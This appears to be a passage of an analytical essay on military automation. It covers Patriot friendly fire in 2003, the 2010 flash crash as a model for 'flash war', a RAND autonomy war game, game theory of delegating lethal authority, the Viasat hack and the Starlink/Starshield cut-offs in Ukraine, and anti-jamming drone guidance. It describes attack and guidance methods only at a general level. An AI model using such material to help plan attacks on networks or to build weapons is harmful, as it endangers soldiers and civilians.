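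The reply is therefore strong for ballistic missiles. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

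The reply does not excuse the shooting down of the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute and would probably have seen the label change if they had waited longer. A rule allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles might have saved that aircraft, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the screens showed a ballistic missile in that case. Preventing that error required better classification or an independent view of the sky.

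Hawley himself supports automatic fire against a mass missile attack and warns that crews who trust a system too little can also fail. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with batteries facing aircraft and missiles at once, but it recommended giving operators more control. It also called for repairing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

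The Army added satellite radios at battalion headquarters, improved the classification software and taught crews to question the system's labels. The British recommended that Tornado cockpits warn of every kind of IFF failure and that crews test the transponder after take-off. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot training was still too short and that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in 2003.

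## The 2010 stock-market crash and a war game between automated forces

When Patriot's software made mistakes in 2003, no automated Iraqi system reacted to them. If both sides in a war had automated their responses, one side's error could set off the other's weapons. There is little battlefield evidence of how two automated forces would interact, so writers rely on a stock-market crash, war games and simple game theory.

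### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The figures are from the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American stock and futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of that report and adds its own analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

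At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale was going.

This rule worked as long as heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another, so trading volume rose even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. If 30,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the rule calls for selling 2,700 in the next. If traders passing contracts back and forth push the volume to 60,000, the rule calls for selling 5,400, even though no new buyer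 has appeared.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to trigger when waiting orders would otherwise push the price too far at once. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price, as it does every morning. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

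After the pause, the program that had started the fall kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The five-second pause helped because it gave buyers time to come back, but it covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled trades at those prices.

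None of this required a program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together with the market's other short-term traders, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Arguably the worst decision was made by a person, who chose a selling rule that ignored the price on a day when traders were already nervous. The seller's role is still in dispute. The market-data firm Nanex argues that the seller's orders all waited for buyers to come to them, while later research found that about half did.

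### From flash crash to flash war

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two hostile drone swarms deployed close together during a crisis. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, or it may lose its drones before it can use them. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple fault could start the shooting. The two sides cannot test their software against each other beforehand, so neither knows how the swarms will interact.

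Altmann and Sauer's lighter example is a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than the other, and the other always charges 30% more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287, so a $50 book passes $20 million in 52 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller's price were fixed.

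The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. If each side's software responds to an attack with 20% more force than it received, ten responses multiply the force about sixfold. This takes 20 seconds at two seconds per response, but 100 minutes if people deliberate for ten minutes before each one, which leaves time to telephone the other side. If one side instead responds with 20% less force than it received, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the fighting slowly dies down. Restraint on one side may therefore be enough to stop the escalation, but neither side knows in advance how the other's software will respond.

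Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 directive on autonomy, has also compared such a conflict to the flash crash. Altmann and Sauer quote his view that victory in a battle between swarms may depend more on "having the best algorithms" than on having the best drones. If he is right, adding a human check to prevent escalation also makes defeat more likely.

The comparison is weakest in how the crash ended. The exchange could stop everyone at once because every trader had to follow its rules. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists in international politics, and a force that stops shooting for five seconds on its own may not survive. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades, whereas deaths in a war are irreversible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that the market recovered quickly but the harm from a flash war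 could be catastrophic.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs all react to the same prices, and their orders arrive almost instantly, whereas weapons must travel and eventually run out. Drones flying at 50 m/s need 200 seconds to cover 10 km, but only 10 seconds to cover 500 m. Keeping swarms apart would therefore work a little like the exchange's trading pause. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the major powers to limit contact between swarms, but doubt that states would accept the loss of military capability.

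The analogy therefore fits best when automated forces are very close together, or in cyberattacks, where no weapon has to travel to its target. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends it to automated retaliation with missiles. Long-range missiles take many minutes to arrive, which gave people time to catch the nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1983. A country that adopted an automatic launch system would be choosing to give up that time.

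### A war game with thinking machines

RAND, an American research institute, used a war game to study this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

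Players could change how much authority their machines had and used these settings to signal resolve. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews aboard important ships and submarines. The Americans and Japanese mostly kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on uncrewed vehicles at the front.

An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, describes the moves in the war game. After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier wasn't modern enough to depend on the system, which is the capability-vulnerability paradox in reverse. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships'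 missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the islands. The allies withdrew out of range and China declared victory, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

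RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Michael Velez-Green say a state escalates inadvertently when it does something on purpose without knowing that it crosses an adversary's red line. Shooting down the uncrewed aircraft fits this definition well. China may have thought that destroying machines carried little risk, since nobody would die.

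But speed does not seem to have made the difference at any move in the Japanese account. The Americans misread a strange order from an AI, and China apparently misjudged how much its enemies would tolerate. Sinking the submarine looks like a deliberate human decision. The game was more like an ordinary escalation to war, in which machines made each side harder to understand, than like the 2010 crash.

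RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are at the front, and most likely when machines make the decisions and mostly people are at the front. People can choose to hold back, and losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. In the game, however, the lack of crews also made the aircraft tempting to shoot down, which is a weakness in this advice. RAND also found that crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack. Remote control also sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works, as Breaking Defense noted in describing a later game set in the South China Sea.

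A single game does not show how likely any of this is. Neither country had deployed such forces on a large scale in 2020, so people had to imagine how the machines would act. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they encourage players to act when real leaders might wait.

The players' nationality can matter too. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the team playing China was willing to be more aggressive towards an American side led by AI. But the whole team was American, and the organisers warned that its members might have assumed Chinese leaders would think as they did. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more careful design, a set of crisis games run in 2023 as a randomized trial to test how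 uncertainty about a rival's AI affects players. Such a trial can show whether the uncertainty changes people's decisions, but not how real weapons would behave.

Wong makes a more modest claim for games, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy one another while "nobody even cares or notices", and the game showed one way that could go wrong.

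### Do rivals force each other to delegate?

In RAND's game, the allies' caution made their conduct less escalatory, but it also let China decide when the conflict would escalate, and the allies could only react. American officials had worried about this problem for years.

On 30 March 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, told a *Washington Post* forum, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." According to Pellerin's *Work* (2016), the Pentagon's report of the event, he made an exception for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. Phalanx and Patriot could already fire by themselves, so the exception had to cover some missile defence too. Work also said that the United States might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

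Altmann and Sauer, citing another news report, say that Work considered even the delegation of lethal authority inexorable. In Pellerin's report, Work uses "inexorable" for unmanned systems, just after discussing aircraft that deliver supplies to soldiers. The difference matters because Work's quoted remarks leave room for a choice, with American restraint depending on what rivals do.

A simple game shows why a choice like this can be hard to preserve. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain or delegate. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each country, with A's payoff first.

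| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by showing restraint. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by showing restraint. Delegating is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

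Suppose delegation also carries a 15% chance of an accident that subtracts 10 points. The lone delegator's payoff would then fall from 4 to 2.5. If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, getting 3 rather than 2.5. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual delegation is still stable too, since a country that restrains while its rival delegates gets only 1.

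The outcome then depends on what each side expects. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, its average payoffs are

restrain: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

delegate: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A country that is 60% sure its rival will show restraint will therefore delegate, even though it would prefer that neither country did.

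That degree of confidence is hard to reach, because a rival can count tanks or missiles but cannot see how much authority their software has. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one, and that the difference could be a single checkbox on a screen. They favour a ban on autonomous weapons, with a "glass box" in each relevant weapon to record sensor data and operators' commands. After a suspicious attack, the state would have to give the encrypted record to international inspectors. This might discourage cheating, but the inspectors would learn of a violation only after the weapon had been used.

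The payoff of 2 for mutual delegation also has to account for the accidents that two automated forces would cause together. If a flash war were likely and terrible enough to push that payoff below 1, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. The risk of a flash war could therefore deter delegation if leaders believed in it before building the weapons.

### Which game are states playing?

Exercises could help to tell the two situations apart. If only one side automates, and umpires count its mistaken attacks as well as its victories, the results will show whether the advantage outweighs the accidents. In the example, a side that automates alone gains one extra point, so restraint can hold only if accidents subtract more than that. The exercises would need plenty of friendly and civilian traffic, as the earlier arithmetic on Patriot's false alarms suggests.

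Altmann and Sauer think rivals could copy or steal the software fairly easily, so the lone delegator's payoff would soon fall from 4 to 2. A state that expected this would have less reason to go first, unless it hoped to win a war before rivals caught up. Altmann and Sauer also worry about such a war, because swarms could be cheap, hard to stop and sent into battle without risking soldiers.

States' behaviour can also help show which game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state delegates even when it is sure that its rival won't, whereas in the game with accidents it delegates mainly because it fears that its rival will, and may take authority back after something goes wrong. Work's remarks fit the game with accidents, though an official who expected to delegate anyway would also have reason to make them. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, American commanders put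 the launchers on standby, which also suggests that accidents affect how much authority states delegate. But Iraq was firing few missiles, so the commanders risked little by being cautious. A similar decision under a mass missile attack would be much stronger evidence.

The pressure to automate probably varies by weapon. A ship facing fast missiles can be lost if its defenses aren't automated, and navies automated them decades ago, but a drone looking for a truck may have minutes to spare.

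### Fear of losing control

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes Horowitz's work as examining arms races and crises through two features of autonomous weapons, their potential to act faster and their potential to reduce human control over what happens on the battlefield. These features give commanders opposing incentives, because speed can win a fight but commanders also need weapons that attack the right target and stop when told to.

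Altmann and Sauer, drawing on Scharre, accept that the risk of "high-tempo fratricide", or friendly fire too fast for anyone to stop, slows adoption by encouraging militaries to keep people in the chain of decisions. Patriot's errors in 2003 came one at a time, and commanders could change procedures between them. A thousand drones running the same faulty software could all make the same mistake at once. An armed force would fear this even if it cared nothing about its enemies or civilians, so this restraint does not depend on goodwill or a treaty.

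Restraint on automation is probably weakest when a country thinks it is about to lose. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, its nuclear retaliation system, out of this fear, and commanders of conventional forces could reason the same way if they expected a faster enemy to destroy them.

Some leaders may also worry more about controlling their officers than their machines. In 2016, Work suggested that "authoritarian regimes" might like weapons that act by themselves because a handful of leaders could then keep the power to use force, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. The American military, by contrast, relied heavily on the judgment of its troops, he said. A ruler who feared a coup could see that judgment as a danger, and so have a reason to automate even if no rival did.

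## Satellite links in the Ukraine war

In RAND's war game, an American cyberattack on a Chinese carrier achieved little because the ship did not depend on the system it lost. Both sides in Ukraine, by contrast, have relied on satellite internet from private companies, and at different times they have lost it to hackers, a software failure and decisions made far from the front. American officers had been promoting this kind of connected warfare since the 1990s.

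### Network-centric warfare

Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) argued in *Network Centric Warfare* that the connections between ships, tanks and aircraft mattered more than the platforms themselves, which military planners had traditionally counted. If every unit shared what its sensors detected, commanders could decide faster, and small units could coordinate without waiting for orders. One of their models was Walmart, which shared sales data with its suppliers so that they could restock its shops quickly.

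They also borrowed a rule from computing that a network's value grows with roughly the square of its number of members. Ten ships can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. But the rule is based on possible connections, and a ship's crew has no use for most of them.

In the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Concept, ships pool their radar data, so one ship can use another's sightings from beyond its own horizon to launch its defensive weapons in time, according to *Using the War Room Process to Explore NCW* (2000).

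In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps criticised the article's reliance on business studies. The comparison with Walmart does leave out the enemy, since retailers rarely jam their rivals' systems. But network-centric warfare, which promised commanders a clear view of the battlefield, still came to dominate American military thinking, according to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*.

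### The capability-vulnerability paradox

*Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) argues that the more a force gains from digital networks, the more it loses when they fail and the more tempting a target they become. Schneider distinguishes a "digitally-enabled" force, which uses networks but can fight without them, from a "digitally-dependent" one, which can't. She thought at the time that few if any states were fully dependent, but that the United States was heading that way.

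One of her examples is the radar of the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The original is hard to read and can take only a few instructions from headquarters. A digital upgrade accepts targets from other units and raises the advertised chance of a kill from 50% to between 72% and 99%. But it also adds software and a network connection that an enemy can attack. Operators who have only used the automated display may also lose the ability to notice a deception and override it.

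Schneider's most controversial claim is that the paradox gives both sides a reason to strike first. Suppose a networked force has a strength of 100, but only 30 without its network, and its rival has 50. The rival will lose if it waits, but if it cuts the network first, it fights with 50 against 30. The stronger side knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to destroy the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. If the stronger side could still fight at 70 without its network, cutting the network would not be enough for the rival to win, and neither side would need to hurry. (The numbers are invented.)

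She therefore recommends that armed forces keep manual modes, practise fighting without data links and avoid plans that fail without a network. But in *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* she concedes that such training takes time away from practising with the digital systems, and that busy commanders could be hard to persuade.

The paradox is more convincing as an explanation of what an enemy will attack than of why wars start. A weaker state would be taking an enormous gamble if it started a war counting on its hackers to succeed. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities can relieve pressure in some political situations and spark a conflict in others.

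By then there was good evidence that American systems were vulnerable. Schneider describes a Navy team that broke into the F-35 fighter's maintenance system without anyone noticing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in October 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and took full control within a day. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber assessments but had awarded some weapons contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Such tests don't measure how often real enemies have broken into American systems.

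### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They used the network's own management system to attack the modems on the ground, leaving the satellite unharmed.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the attack unfolded. The attackers got in through a misconfigured virtual private network (VPN), a system that lets authorised staff connect to a company's internal network from outside. They then reached the part of the network that controlled customers' modems. From 03:02 UTC, modems inside Ukraine flooded the network with traffic, making it hard for other modems to stay online. At about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe began dropping off the network, and tens of thousands were offline within about 45 minutes.

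The attackers had sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. The modems accepted the commands because they came from the system that was supposed to control the modems. A factory reset could repair the damage, but Viasat could fix only some modems remotely, and by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

Outside researchers agree with Viasat about the VPN, according to Aerospace America. In some accounts, the attackers then used a software-update server to deliver a data-wiping program called AcidRain, but Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had misused its normal update process.

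The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of Viasat's network. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The wind-turbine maker Enercon lost remote control of 5,800 turbines. In May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia.

The military effect of the 2022 Viasat attack is disputed. Steinbrecher, in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, cites a Reuters report from March 2022 in which Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Zhora later said the damage to military communications had been limited because satellite was a backup to landlines. Viasat said the attack did not affect government users, but that statement covers only the government customers it managed directly. A Ukrainian unit with an ordinary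 modem from a distributor would probably have counted as a household.

Russia attacked a communications network in the first hours of the war, as Schneider's theory would predict. But Russia was the stronger side and had already massed an invasion force, so the attack does not support her claim that vulnerable networks make war more likely. If Zhora's later account is right, Ukraine was digitally enabled but not yet dependent, in Schneider's terms.

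### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

That changed with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink has thousands of satellites at around 550 km, whereas KA-SAT is a single satellite in the high orbit that delays a drone's video and commands. A signal can reach a Starlink satellite overhead and return in less than a hundredth of a second, which makes it practical to steer a moving drone by satellite. The terminals also resist jamming, according to The Insider.

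The terminals were also cheap and easy to get. *Starlink* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka republished by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Ukrainian forces used them first for ordinary communications and later for ground robots, supply drones and some attack drones. It says there are tens of thousands of terminals along the front. It also says that Musk switched off terminals during Ukrainian operations in 2022 and 2023, which started a debate about the danger of relying on him. The army still expanded its use of Starlink.

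On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide. Polskie Radio reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that it was down "across the entire front" and later said service had returned by about 1:05 a.m. A Starlink vice president blamed "key internal software services that operate the core network", according to NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025). There is no sign that Russia was involved.

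Brovdi said crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another commander postponed several missions. There is no public count of missions or lives lost, so the outage's effect on the fighting is hard to measure. A second failure later cut Starlink service along the front for about half an hour one morning, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

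### Cutting off Russia's terminals

Russian forces used Starlink too, although they had to obtain terminals through intermediaries. In late 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon began using it to hit moving vehicles on the highway that supplied Ukrainian troops in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukraine asked SpaceX for help.

By 31 January 2026, Starlink terminals in Ukraine lost their connection if they moved faster than 90 km/h, The Insider reports, although Oboronka gives the limit as 72 km/h. Either limit was low enough to stop most drones from using the service. Then, on 5 February, SpaceX cut off every terminal not on a Ukrainian "white list", according to the Polish research centre OSW (2026). Soldiers registered their terminals through Delta, the army's battlefield software, and civilians registered theirs through government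 offices or a website.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called Russian forces' loss of Starlink access a "catastrophe". A source in the Ukrainian General Staff said Russia was attacking less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). One person told the BBC Russia had lost half its capacity to attack, but the BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* cautioned that it was too early to judge.

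Most of these claims come from Ukrainians, who had reason to exaggerate. But Russian military bloggers also complained about the cut-off, so it clearly hurt Russian forces. It is less clear how long the effect lasted, since Beskrestnov himself said on 9 February that Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front.

### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's faster drones kept working because they used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection above about 160 km/h, without warning. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

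Full speed returned on 24 October, but the limit was back by 12 November. By the end of November, it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that restrictions remained.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites two American officials and a Western one for the claim in its title. Musk said that only the US military or the president could set such limits. Trump said that neither he nor Musk was responsible, but *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that Musk ordered the October limits. According to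 *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), President Zelensky told reporters that SpaceX had blamed "some kind of technical issue". It would be strange for a technical fault to follow the front line, and Zelensky said that terminals tested at 180 km/h inside the European Union had worked normally.

The limit barely affected fixed terminals or the short-range drones that pilots fly by radio, but it hurt two other kinds of drone. Mid-range strike drones, which attack Russian supply lines 50 to 200 km away, normally fly at about twice the limit, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). A drone crosses 100 km of defended territory in about 19 minutes at 320 km/h but needs more than 37 at 160 km/h, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot it down. Pilots told the Journal that they now often need more drones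 to hit each target.

The problem is worse for interceptor drones, because one held to 160 km/h cannot chase down Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which fly at 330 to 600 km/h. Zelensky said some of the jet-powered drones had already got through for this reason.

Schneider's paradox mostly concerns threats from enemies, but here the danger came from Ukraine's own supplier or its most important ally. An air force can defend a radar site against bombers, but it has no such defence against someone entitled to change a satellite link's settings.

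### How automation makes network failures worse

Automated networks can make a failure worse in at least four ways, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The best-documented weakness of a shared network is that one fault can reach every unit at once. If 100 units each have a separate radio that fails 1% of the time, on average one radio is down and the other 99 still work. If they all share one network that fails 1% of the time, the average is the same, but all 100 units lose contact together. This happened to Viasat's modems and twice to Starlink, and the Starshield limit affected every fast drone overnight.

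Machines may also act on false data before anyone checks it. Viasat's modems executed destructive commands because they came from a trusted source. The white list caused a milder version of the problem when it disconnected some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered their private terminals, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Catastrophe' for Russia as forces lose Starlink access across front line*. The closest case involving a weapon was an accident in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 after, in Hawley's account, interference had created a false missile track. None of the cases here involves an enemy hacking an automated weapon's network to trick it into firing, so that danger remains an inference.

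Hawley documented a decline in manual skills among Patriot crews, and Schneider infers that the skills of digital radar operators will decline too. Ukraine provides little evidence of this. After their satellite links were cut off in February 2026, Russian drone pilots went back to radio within days. Their problem was that Ukrainians could listen in, as a battalion officer explained to Post (2026) in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*.

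Finally, a lost link may leave the decision to attack to the weapon's software. This too is an inference, because in the outages described here people mostly cancelled the mission or lost the drone. But an army that keeps losing drones this way has a strong reason to build ones that can finish an attack by themselves, and both sides in Ukraine have done so in response to jamming.

### Are networks still better than radios?

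Supporters of networked warfare can reply that a network with many routes and suppliers is sturdier than the radios it replaced. A jammer or a hill can cut a single radio link, but a network can send the message by another path. The war supports much of this argument. Starlink's outage of two and a half hours was short for a service that Ukrainian troops had used under fire for more than three years. Russia also went to great trouble to obtain Starlink, which it would hardly have done if the service were less reliable than radio.

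Using several services makes a total outage much less likely, provided their failures are unrelated. Three such services that are each down 1% of the time will all be down together only 0.0001% of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. Starlink's thousands of satellites provide many routes, but they all depend on the same core software and the same company. A bad software update or a decision by the company could therefore easily disable the network, even though it would be very hard to destroy with missiles.

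Adding alternatives to SpaceX's service is difficult and often expensive. Brovdi called for more than one means of communication after the July 2025 outage, but many drones still worked only with SpaceX's service when the Starshield limits took effect 15 months later. Units often have to send these drones back to the manufacturer to adapt them to another system, according to UA.News' *Starshield's speed restrictions are hampering the operations of Ukrainian drones*. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Drones can relay signals for one another, but the equipment is expensive and the video often lags. OneWeb, a European satellite service, has a much smaller network than Starlink and more expensive terminals.

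Some Ukrainian units have turned to HiSKY, an Israeli satellite company. Ukrainian forces reportedly used its network in a strike on the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, according to 24tv.ua's *Не лише на збиття реактивних БпЛА*. A second supplier can therefore work in combat, but an army that waits until the first one fails has to refit its drones during the war.

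## Jamming and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

The Starshield limits did not affect most of Ukraine's small attack drones, because pilots fly them by ordinary radio. These first-person-view (FPV) drones are small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, that by 2025 Ukraine was making 4.5 million of them a year. Jamming often cuts their radio link. An army can respond by keeping the pilot connected some other way, or by having the drone finish the attack without the pilot. Ukraine and Russia have each done both, and Russia has reportedly gone further and sent drones that pick their own targets.

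### Why pilots lose the picture near the target

Pilots often lose the video and control signals in the last few hundred metres of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, gives several reasons, including the portable jammers with a range of 200 to 300 m that Russian troops use to protect valuable equipment. At the drone, the signal from a jammer 200 m away is 2,500 times stronger than the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 10 km away.

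Flying low can break the link without any jamming. By the earlier formula for a ship's radar, if the pilot's antenna stands on a 4 m mast, a drone 20 km away over flat ground drops below the horizon at a height of about 8 m. Hills and buildings can block the signal when the drone is higher, and a drone attacking a vehicle has to descend to hit it.

Even a working link may be too slow for a moving target, since CSIS puts the delay at two to three seconds. Ukrainian pilots also lose drones to their own side's jammers.

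### How the drone finishes the attack

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it before the drone comes within range of the jammer. An onboard computer then looks for the marked object in each new video frame and steers towards it without the radio link, so jamming that link no longer stops the attack. In a system made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

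NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of this company's drone outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 m, which would take 30 seconds at 60 km/h.

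A person has still chosen the target, so this keeps a human in the loop. But if the link is dead, the pilot can't call off the attack when an ambulance pulls up beside the target. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but a drone, unlike a shell, can change targets on the way. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

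An example shows why armies accept this. Suppose a unit launches 100 piloted drones and 60 lose their link. If 80% of the other 40 hit their targets, the unit gets 32 hits. If guidance lets 70% of the 60 hit as well, it gets another 42, for a total of 74.

The benefit depends on how much the enemy jams. If only 10 drones lost their link, guidance would raise the total from 72 to 79. Suppose each drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100, the top of the range that CSIS gives for The Fourth Law's module.

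| Drones that lose their link | Cost per hit without guidance | Cost per hit with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | $694 | $759 |
| 60 of 100 | $1,563 | $811 |

With little jamming, guidance makes each hit slightly more expensive. With heavy jamming, it nearly halves the cost. Russia's jammers therefore gave Ukraine a reason to buy guidance that it might otherwise have considered a waste of money, and Ukraine's jammers did the same for Russia. (Apart from the price of the module, the figures are invented.)

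### Finding the way without satellites

Drones that fly far beyond the front also need to navigate, and jamming can block signals from navigation satellites as well as from pilots. CSIS describes a 60 km wide strip of electronic warfare systems along the border, which Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross to reach targets in Russia.

A drone can instead navigate by sight. It carries satellite images of the area, and a camera films the ground below. The onboard computer searches the stored images for the place where roads, rivers and other features match the camera's view. Between matches, it can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts between frames, but small errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the drone will be 1 km off after 50 km. A good match every 5 km would keep the error to about 100 m. (These figures are invented too.) Fog or fresh snow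 can make matches much harder to find.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its drones use this method against supply routes and depots up to 200 km behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U attack drone also compares camera images with stored photos of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

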